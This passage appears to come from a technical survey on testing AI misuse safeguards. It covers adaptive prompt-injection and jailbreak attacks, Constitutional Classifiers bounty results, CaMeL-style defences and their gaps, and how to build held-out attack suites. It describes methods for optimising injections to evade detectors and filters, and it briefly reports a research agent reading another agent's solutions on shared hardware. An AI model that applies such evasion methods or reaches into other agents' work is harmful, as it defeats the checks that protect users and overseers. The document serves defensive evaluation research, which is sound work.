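Several months before the twelve-defence study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) matched an attack to each of eight prompt-injection defences. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence. The study used 100 test cases and two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B.

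For most defences, they adapted GCG to make the agent call the attacker's chosen tool. Against a detector, they also optimised the text to look harmless. One fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. Against a filter that blocks gibberish, they switched to a method that produces readable text. Against a defence that paraphrases incoming text, they optimised the attack so that the paraphrase would contain the working injection.

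Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. Without any defence, the original injections had worked 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Those injections were not optimised, whereas the adaptive attacks on the defended agents were, so the comparison does not show that the defences made Llama worse. The test covered a single exchange with each agent, and Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks. The attacks used existing methods, and their success refutes any claim that these defences are robust to a white-box attacker.

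### Attackers who learn over several rounds

Real attackers can usually try again. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much this helps them in 21 scenarios. In one, an assistant reads a rebuttal written by the attacker and recommends whether to accept a scientific paper. The attacker is a language model that sees the defender's earlier replies and whether each attempt worked, while the defender starts afresh each time. A contest ends at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds.

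In an abstract presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Jain and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded in 0–1% of contests in the first round and in 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. A revised version gives slightly lower final figures: 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tester who stopped after one round would have concluded that all three models resisted nearly every attack. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the final figures also depend on when the testers stopped.

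More attempts alone do not explain the rise. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they could not. Attacks also succeeded more often when the defender started afresh (57% of contests) than when it remembered the conversation (31%). If an attacker can open a new session, the developer should rely on the higher figure.

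Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attack sequences. The sequences worked again 67% of the time on the original model, but only 12% of the time on other models. A list of successful attacks is therefore a weak test of a different model, even if every attack on the list was adaptive when it was first used.

The benefit of pooling attackers is less clear. The ICML abstract reports that three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, and the revised version gives 1.7 to 2.2 times. But the three together had three times as many contests. No two winning texts in the revised data were identical, so every win counted as a distinct attack. With all the contests to itself, the best attacker would probably have won more than the pool did. Against Claude, for example, it won 15 of its 105 contests. At that rate it would have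 won about 45 of 315, while the pool won 25.

Counting broken scenarios shows more clearly what a variety of attackers adds. The Claude attacker alone broke seven scenarios on Claude, eight on GPT-5.4 and nine on Gemini. Adding the other two attackers left the Claude count at seven but raised the GPT-5.4 count to nine and the Gemini count to twelve. One of the added scenarios involved a game merchant that an attacker could trick into giving goods away. The Claude attacker never managed this in 15 contests, while the GPT-5.4 attacker managed it in eight. Pooling attackers seems worthwhile mainly for finding kinds of failure that one attacker misses.

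The overall rates also hide opposite weaknesses. In a larger repeat with 60 contests per model, Claude leaked a previous user's secret 30 times and never accepted the forged paper review, while Gemini leaked the secret three times and accepted the review 26 times. The scenarios are limited because the models had no working tools and some checks count any appearance of a forbidden string, even in a harmless reply. A broader check of the same replies raised total successes from 108 to 152.

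### Success rates in system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, but the quality of these tests has been uneven. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's 2025 card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reused a fixed set of known attacks.

Anthropic has reported how often an adaptive attacker built by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, given different numbers of attempts. Against coding agents, the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures.

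If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{n}$$

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported 63.0% is much lower, so some targets were probably far harder to attack than others. No one could have worked that out from the single-attempt figure. A reader also needs to know how many attempts an attacker could make before somebody noticed.

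### A standard adaptive attacker

AutoAttack has no equivalent for language models. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need to Break LLMs*, proposed Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO) to fill the gap. An attacking model writes jailbreaks, the target replies and a judge scores the replies for harm. IHO then trains the attacking model to prefer the jailbreaks that drew more harmful replies, and repeats the process. IHO needs only the target's replies, so it can attack a model and its filters together.

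In a revised version, Limbach and colleagues trained the attacker on 60 harmful requests and tested it on 40 held-out ones, allowing 512 replies from the target per request. Against circuit breakers, IHO succeeded 72% of the time on the held-out requests, while the best of seven rival methods managed 25%. When they added a filter, IHO reached 57% and the best rival 20%. IHO's advantage was smaller on undefended models. They also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter, and succeeded with up to 92.5% of the requests. They had planned to test an OpenAI model, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing.

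Training an attacker on a judge's scores encourages it to fool the judge. One of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of the supposedly harmful replies without knowing which attack had produced them. The team used the share that really were harmful, *p*, to correct the success rate over *B* requests:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[1-(1-p)^{K_i}\right]$$

Here *K<sub>i</sub>* is the number of replies to request *i* that the judge labelled harmful. If *p* is 0.5, a request with one such reply counts as 50% broken and a request with five counts as 97% broken. Automated judges had overstated success by up to 213%, but IHO still did much better than competing methods after the correction. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, so the corrected figure will be too high if an attack causes the judge to make the same mistake repeatedly on one request.

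The revised paper calls IHO "adapting" instead of "adaptive", a fair concession because IHO adjusts to a target's replies but nobody studies the defence and redesigns the attack. Limbach and colleagues criticise the attacks by Nasr and colleagues for needing manual changes, enormous computing power and private models, which are good reasons to want a standard tool. But Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against circuit breakers, on different requests and with a different judge, so a low score against IHO would not be enough to call a defence robust. IHO also targets jailbreaks, and the experiments did not cover agents that read injected text.

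### Defences that enforce rules outside the model

Some developers accept that an agent's model may be fooled, and use ordinary software to restrict what the agent can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, but cannot instruct the first. The software labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels before each tool call. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, while an undefended system solved 84%.

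Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the address given in a document. In CaMeL, one model writes the program from the user's request before a second model reads the document, so text in the document cannot add a step that deletes files. Trying thousands of injections to add a step would waste time unless the software has a bug. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

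An attacker can still change the address. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, because the agent uses a permitted tool with a value that the attacker chose. CaMeL's labels can stop it only if somebody has written a policy that forbids sending minutes to an address from an untrusted source. A strict policy would also block the user's legitimate request. If the software asks the user to approve such cases, the attacker can try to deceive the user, who may be tired of giving approvals.

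Untrusted text can also influence which part of a program runs. If the user asks the agent to add an email to the calendar only when it contains a meeting request, the sender helps decide whether the agent adds it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and accepts that its own extension of CaMeL allows it. It also describes a gap in the labels. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an untrusted document meets some condition. If the document doesn't meet it, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it now reveals that the condition failed.

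*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in reruns of CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. Both succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model had written a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, which defeated the separation between the two models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The security and utility of such a system therefore depend on its policies, and a tester should report both under the same policies.

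Those policies may suit only one benchmark. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its comparisons because it could not faithfully reproduce CaMeL's benchmark-specific policies. Li and Wen (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that existing benchmarks are also too easy for defences because the outside text in them never contains instructions that the agent needs. Their benchmark has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases, and includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignores all instructions in outside text would look safe on AgentDojo but would struggle on AgentDyn.

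Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list and can extend it during a task, so the researchers designed injections to make a forbidden action look necessary and already approved. They used a seven-billion-parameter agent and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings.

Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knows the defence can fall back on the standard attack, so a lower rate means the adaptive attack was weak. Taking the more successful of the two attacks in each setting gives about 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect the wording of their adaptive attack made the agent itself less likely to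 obey. They work for a security company that builds products on this kind of defence, but they are open about the limits of the test. They did not try an optimised attack, or one that reaches its goal using only the actions Progent already permits.

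## Human testers and measured effort: Constitutional Classifiers

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, human testers collectively found attacks that an automated search missed. Developers who want a hard test often pay outsiders to attack a safeguard, and some publish how many hours the attacks took. The best-documented example is the testing of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic developed to keep its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

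### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, placed one classifier in front of the model to check requests and another behind it to check replies. Both are language models fine-tuned for the task. Their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers turned the rules into training data in four steps:

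1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests covering each category, then answered them.
2. Software translated and reworded these examples, or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote new attacks.
4. The researchers added harmless requests, so that the classifiers would learn not to block too much.

If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new data.

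The output classifier reads a reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system can't take back a decision to stop, so by the end of training the classifier's prediction is its highest estimate so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here *z*<sub>τ</sub> is the classifier's raw score at token τ, and σ converts it to a probability. If the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, then *p* is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would stop the reply at the second token.

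### The bug bounty

Through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, Anthropic offered to pay outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful requests in a field. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because they were mainly worried about novices. Making a weapon takes many steps, and novices cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so they need reliable and detailed help with nearly every step.

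Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. It described the system's structure to them and gave them ten forbidden questions. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

The researchers scored testers' answers against a list of key details for each question, which they drew up using answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for that model's answers. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

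None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all of their reports. Sharma and colleagues think even these figures overstate the attackers' success, because many high-scoring answers were not very useful.

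"Constitutional Classifiers" estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This may be too high because the estimate comes from usage logs calibrated against hours that testers reported themselves.

The system that survived this testing was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The bounty therefore showed only that a very strict filter can withstand many attackers. One report also seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let testers see up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Leaving this report out is fair in a test of the classifiers, although a real attacker could have used the fault just as well.

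Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version of the classifiers to block chemical-weapons requests. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations they checked, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A similar version with the broader rules from the bounty refused about 1.74% of traffic. In automated tests, the chemical-weapons version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while Claude's own training blocked 14%. The tests included methods absent from the classifiers' training data, but the set of attacks was fixed.

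### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000.

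Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal. It considered another borderline, because the finder had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method to several questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks.

One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours may seem much worse than none in 4,720, but the difference could easily be luck. If testers found them at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be

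$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28$$

Participants in the challenge also got quick feedback on each answer from an automated grader, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out if they worked. The grader made few mistakes that mattered. Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

### What the universal criterion leaves out

When Anthropic announced the bounty results, the software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the testers' goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

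Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in reply. Suppose a task has *N* steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. This was the rate of the study's most successful tester. If the steps are independent and the attacker needs detailed answers to all of them, the chance of success is 0.6<sup>*N*</sup>, or 0.6% for ten steps. A safeguard that often fails on single questions might therefore still prevent most novices from finishing the task.

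An attacker who fails at one step can try another method, which weakens this argument. Two of the four winners in the public challenge switched methods in this way and got detailed answers to all eight questions, the same result as the person who found the universal jailbreak. In the bounty, four reports met the half-detail standard on even the most resistant question. The testers as a group therefore had answers to all ten questions, although no single report did. A universal jailbreak is more convenient and easier to share, but an attacker can get the answers without one.

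### A cheaper system, tested again

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the original output filter missed some harmful replies in further testing because it didn't have access to the request. Anthropic replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the request. The new classifier used a larger model to check replies and cost 50% more to run.

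To reduce the computing required, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not block the user, so the first stage can flag exchanges freely. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already produced. They estimate that such a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion. The final version's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

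Paid testers attacked all four versions, trying to get answers to eight questions each time. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is a method that got the model to answer at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Of these, answered all eight | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
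|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are clearly large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding one in the final system is unsurprising. Even at the oldest system's rate, the average would be 3.7, and testers would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

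Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It replaced half of the questions, gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and paid more for methods that got answers to every question. Most of these changes probably made the testers more effective, so the later systems may be better than the raw comparison suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. They define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the final system's one high-risk vulnerability meets that definition. However, they base their headline result on finding no jailbreak that answered all eight questions.

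### Whose hours?

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, but the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported spending only 30. The total measures how much testing Anthropic did. The 30 hours is closer to the effort an attacker would need, although it leaves out the time spent by everyone who tried and failed.

In the first bounty, 183 active testers spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each. Finding a method that got the system with separate filters to answer all eight questions took an average of 27 hours, and finding the one that did so with the exchange classifier took 100. Many testers in the first bounty may have stopped before they had worked long enough to succeed.

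### The UK AI Security Institute's guidance and figures

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards and has tried to make such evaluations more rigorous. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes a step-by-step plan, made up of five principles, for evaluating technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. AISI argues that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress in many parts of machine learning, and expects them to do the same for safeguards. The definition of a universal jailbreak has changed over time, which shows why the problem needs to be stated first. AISI followed the guidance with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

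AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. To meet AISI's demanding standard, a jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to break a system has changed. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. This is good evidence of progress, but the two times measure different work. The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new method for the second. If someone had already published that method, breaking the second system might also have taken minutes.

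Progress has also been uneven. AISI found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that the same model was often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, one of its researchers said that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much a company invests in its defences.

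Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

A system card can state in a few lines who tested the model, how long they spent and what they found. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that drew out forbidden content on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

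OpenAI also hired outside experts to attack the biological and cybersecurity safeguards. The card does not list the number of testers or their hours for these campaigns. It reports that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from the campaigns. By then those jailbreaks were a static attack set, so it is unclear how long a new one would take to find.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, gives less detail about testing. It describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company retested known jailbreaks and ran new automated attacks, but the overview gives no hours for human testers. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the attacks, a reader can't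 use these rates to estimate the effort an attacker would need.

### Is a defence that takes longer to break worth having?

Nasr and colleagues think a defence that can be broken with ordinary computing resources should not count as secure. The best argument for this view is that many people can use a jailbreak once one attacker has found it. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to invent might take a novice a few minutes to copy. The price is also low for a well-funded attacker. Anthropic offered $20,000 for a universal jailbreak in the public challenge, while Wallace and colleagues assumed a seven-figure budget when they tested gpt-oss. A delay of one working day offers little protection if a single success could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

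Anthropic argues that the comparison with a test is misleading, because a company can respond to real attackers. It can find and investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters, and update the filters when it discovers a weakness. During the public challenge, Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. OpenAI also aims to add "friction" for attackers. It may restrict or ban suspicious accounts, while verified security professionals can apply for wider access. AISI adds that delaying attackers is useful even if they eventually succeed, because governments and other institutions can use the time to prepare. It calls this period an adaptation buffer.

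The later bounties offer some evidence that monitoring could help. When Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, they included only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The 198,000 queries to the final system therefore included at least 9,900 refusals, a rate at least 100 times that for ordinary traffic. A company should be able to notice accounts like these. However, the count leaves out testers who were refused less often, and a careful attacker could spread the work over many accounts. Providers do sometimes suspend accounts, as OpenAI did to Limbach and colleagues during their research.

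There is less evidence that quick repair works. OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI's six-hour attack, but AISI could not confirm that the changes worked. Neither repair nor monitoring helps once a developer has published a model's weights, so the first view is much harder to argue against for open models.

For a hosted model, making jailbreaks take more effort probably reduces misuse, especially by people with little skill or patience. We don't know how much it reduces misuse by determined attackers, because none of these tests measured how far an attacker gets before losing the account. Anthropic or OpenAI could find out by having testers use ordinary accounts, without a grader and with bans in force, and counting how many get their answers.

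## How to build the suite: what to hold out, and from whom

TAR withstood most of the 26 attackers its developers chose, then failed when outsiders changed the learning-rate schedule. A longer list of similar attackers would probably not have revealed the weakness. A good suite depends more on which attacks the developers saw while building the defence, and on who chose the rest. The earlier cases suggest this procedure:

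1. Fix the threat model and decide what counts as a successful attack.
2. List the ways in which attacks can vary: attack family, data, optimiser, settings such as the learning rate, budget, access and random seed.
3. Divide these variations among training attackers, which the defence trains against, development attackers, which its developers use to find and fix weaknesses, and sealed attackers, which the developers do not see until they have finished.
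4. Freeze the defence, including any filters, prompts and thresholds.
5. Run the sealed attackers.
6. Let people who know the full design build new attacks against the frozen defence.
7. Publish the weights, or give outsiders enough access to repeat the tests.

A team has to set the success criterion before it sees any results, because afterwards it can usually find one that its defence meets. For a safeguard on biological knowledge, an attack might count as successful if it raises accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions above 50% while keeping at least 90% of the model's general ability.

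If the developers change anything after step 4, they have a new defence, which the sealed results don't describe. The frozen version should also be the one people will use, unlike the misconfigured copy of GPT-5.5's safeguards that AISI received.

### Near and far tests

A held-out attack can still be very similar to one the defence was trained against. Changing the learning rate produces a similar attack, using a new attack family produces a very different one, and changing the optimiser or dataset usually produces something in between.

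R2D2 shows why a suite needs both near and far tests. It withstood other suffix optimisers, which were near tests, but not TAP, which was a far one. A near test uses an attack similar to those in training, but it can still break a defence, as the schedule change did to TAR.

Testers can hold something out along each axis:

- Settings: include values outside the range used in training, not only values between those already tried.
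- Optimiser: seal one that works by a different rule, since two versions of the same optimiser may get stuck in the same place.
- Data: seal a collection from a different source, not a random part of a collection the developers have.
- Budget: seal a budget about ten times the largest one used in development.
- Access: develop a filter against attackers who see only the final reply, then show the sealed attackers its confidence scores.
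- Attack family: seal a mechanism absent from training, such as abliteration for a safeguard trained against fine-tuning.

The sealed set should also include combinations, because a real attacker can change the data, optimiser and budget all at once.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A developer who knows of only four or five attack families may not want to keep one out of training permanently. The alternative is to train the defence several times, leaving out a different family each time, and test each version on the family it has not seen. Let *S* be the safety score, *d*<sub>all</sub> the defence trained on every family, and *d*<sub>−f</sub> the version trained without family *f*. The cost of not having seen the family is

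$$G_f = S(d_{\text{all}}, f) - S(d_{-f}, f)$$

If the full defence blocks 95% of attacks from a family and the version trained without that family blocks 60%, the developer should expect a drop of roughly 35 points when attackers invent something new. This estimate applies to the training method rather than the released model, which will normally have been trained on every family.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this method on AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from the four families left out in turn, with no false alarms. This is good evidence of transfer among those four families, but they all have the same goal and may have much in common. The ordinary prompts in the test came from the same pool as those in training, so AdvGuard may raise false alarms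 with other users.

A stricter version is to train the defence on one kind of example and test it on everything else. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) introduces a jailbreak defence that adjusts selected parts of a model's attention mechanism. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding handwritten jailbreaks and GCG attacks to the training data raised this to only 96.58%. The defence may have learned to recognise harmful requests however they are disguised, or the test attacks may have been weak. An adaptive attack would help to distinguish between these explanations.

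Attack families have to differ in mechanism, not just in name. A developer who counts GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ as three families could hold one out and still train on two similar attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) avoids some of this duplication by grouping similar attacks, then choosing representatives of each group.

The choice of attack family can change which defence looks best. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attacked several safeguards with a genetic search and with a search driven by a language model. One safeguard, the guard, let through 3% of the genetic search's attempts but 19% of the language-model search's. The language-model search tried a median of 24 candidates per behaviour, compared with 720 for the genetic search, so a larger number of candidates cannot explain the difference.

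The budgets do make another of the paper's results hard to interpret. Against a prompt that encourages the model to refuse, the genetic search succeeded 75% of the time and the other search 7%. The genetic search may work better against that safeguard, or it may have had more attempts. Testers comparing attack families should give them equal budgets, but an equal number of queries is not always fair. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one short suffix. Their own evolutionary search had at most 800 queries. A limit on total computation is often a better way to compare such different methods.

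### Is the held-out data really new?

Two datasets with different names can contain much the same material, as the RepNoise and TAR evaluations showed.

A large dataset can still have little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that every suffix in one widely varied set of attacks was attached to the same request, so a detector could have scored well just by recognising that request. The researchers built a new set with 850 different requests and tested each request with and without the suffixes. Comparing the two versions shows whether a detector reacts to the attack or just to the request.

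A practical way to check for overlap is to search for long runs of shared words, then compare passages by meaning, which can catch translations and paraphrases, and finally have a person read the closest matches. Testers should also trace where the questions came from. For example, an attacker may legitimately fine-tune on the papers behind the WMDP biosecurity questions, but the test then measures whether the model can learn from the source material, not whether it can recover knowledge from elsewhere.

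### Repeating each attack

Random seeds are the easiest thing to vary, and a single run can be very misleading. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten replies to each jailbreak prompt and had a judge score them. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest, so a tester who generated only one reply could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success.

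Testers may also need more repeats as the attack budget grows. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack on TAR with five different data orders, the attacker's loss stayed high in all five runs for about 500 steps, then began to vary between them, so three repeats at 500 steps would have made the safeguard look stable. Testers should also check that the data order changes between runs, which TAR's first evaluation failed to ensure.

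### Who holds the sealed attackers

Someone other than the developers should hold the sealed attackers, because even careful developers will be tempted to look at a surprising failure and fix it. A separate team at the same company could do this, but an outside body with no stake in the result is better, such as a government institute like AISI or the maintainers of a benchmark.

Before the defence is ready, the holder can publish a cryptographic hash of the attack files, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. When the holder later releases the files, anybody can confirm that they date from before the test. ImageNet-UA has no such check and relies on trust.

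Sealing a suite does not keep an attack secret if defenders can guess it. Anyone who has read the re-tests of TAR will expect the suite to include parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and may train against it. This is sensible because real attackers use it too, but the attack is then no longer held out. A new dataset or a newly invented method is easier to keep secret than a well-known one.

Sealed attackers also become less useful once their results have guided a repair, for the same reason that TAR's two-stage attacker did. Even if a team sees only the scores, it can use them to select the version that scored highest. If it submits 20 equally good versions of a defence, and chance alone shifts each score with a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 5.6 points better than it is.

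The holder should therefore limit submissions and prepare several batches of attackers. After developers have used the results from one batch to repair the defence, the holder can release that batch for development and test the next version with a new one.

These precautions also apply to AI agents that help with the research. In *Claudini* (2026), a study in which agents design attack algorithms, one agent noticed that another was using the same processors. It read the other agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers restarted the run from an earlier point. An agent that is improving a defence should not have access to the machine where the sealed attackers are stored.

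### Positive controls

Every attack in the suite should first succeed on an undefended model, with the same budget it will have against the defence. Otherwise its failure is not evidence that the defence works, as with AgentDojo's fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* applies this check by first keeping the attacks that work on its target models, then giving them the same query budgets against the defences.

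For safeguards that remove knowledge, the tester needs a control model with a weak safeguard that a competent attack can remove. The undefended model won't work as a control because it scores 70.5% on the WMDP biosecurity questions without any attack, so even an attack that does nothing would appear to succeed.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested such a model when they measured what each part of TAR contributed. With only the ordinary safeguard that TAR starts from, the model scored 27.3% before attack and an average of 61.6% afterwards, so the attacks recovered about 79% of the lost accuracy. A tester could require each attack to recover at least half of the lost accuracy on a control like this.

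If an attack fails the control, the tester should not count its failure against the defended model as evidence of robustness, but should still count any success. The tester should run the controls before looking at any results for the defence, to avoid finding reasons to exclude the attacks that worked.

People who re-test someone else's defence need to show that they have implemented it properly, by testing it against an attack it should resist. Hossain and colleagues checked their implementation of CRL, a relative of circuit breakers, by attacking it with GCG. The defence cut GCG's success rate from 15% to 5%, so its later failure against fine-tuning was probably not due to a coding mistake.

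### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to test a fine-tuning safeguard using three datasets, four optimisers, three learning rates, two tuning methods and three budgets. It could divide them like this:

| Axis | Training attackers | Added for development | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Collection A | Collection B | Collection C, from another source |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Schedule-free AdamW; gradient descent with momentum | Adadelta |
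| Learning rate | Medium | High | Low |
| Tuning method | All weights | None | A small added set of weights |
| Budget | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |

The number of configurations is

$$3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 = 216$$

and running each with three random seeds takes 648 runs. The developers can use any combination that has no sealed value, which gives them 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 24 configurations. The other 192 contain something new. Of these, 68 have one sealed value, 74 have two and 50 have three or more.

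Varying one axis at a time from a single starting point, roughly as TAR's developers did, would take only 11 configurations. But the team would miss any failure that occurs only when an attacker combines changes, such as the new dataset with the new tuning method.

All 216 configurations fine-tune the model, so they belong to the same attack family. The team still needs a few far tests from outside the grid, such as abliteration or a prompt-based attack.

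### Grid, random sample or guided search

The full grid shows exactly which combinations cause trouble, but it takes a lot of compute. The 648 runs would take about 1.2 million training steps, 90% of them in the 5,000-step attacks. If the learning rate stays constant during an attack, the team can save the model after 50 and 500 steps of each long run instead of running the short attacks separately. This cuts the number of runs to 216 but saves only about 10% of the steps. The grid also tests only three learning rates, however many runs the team does.

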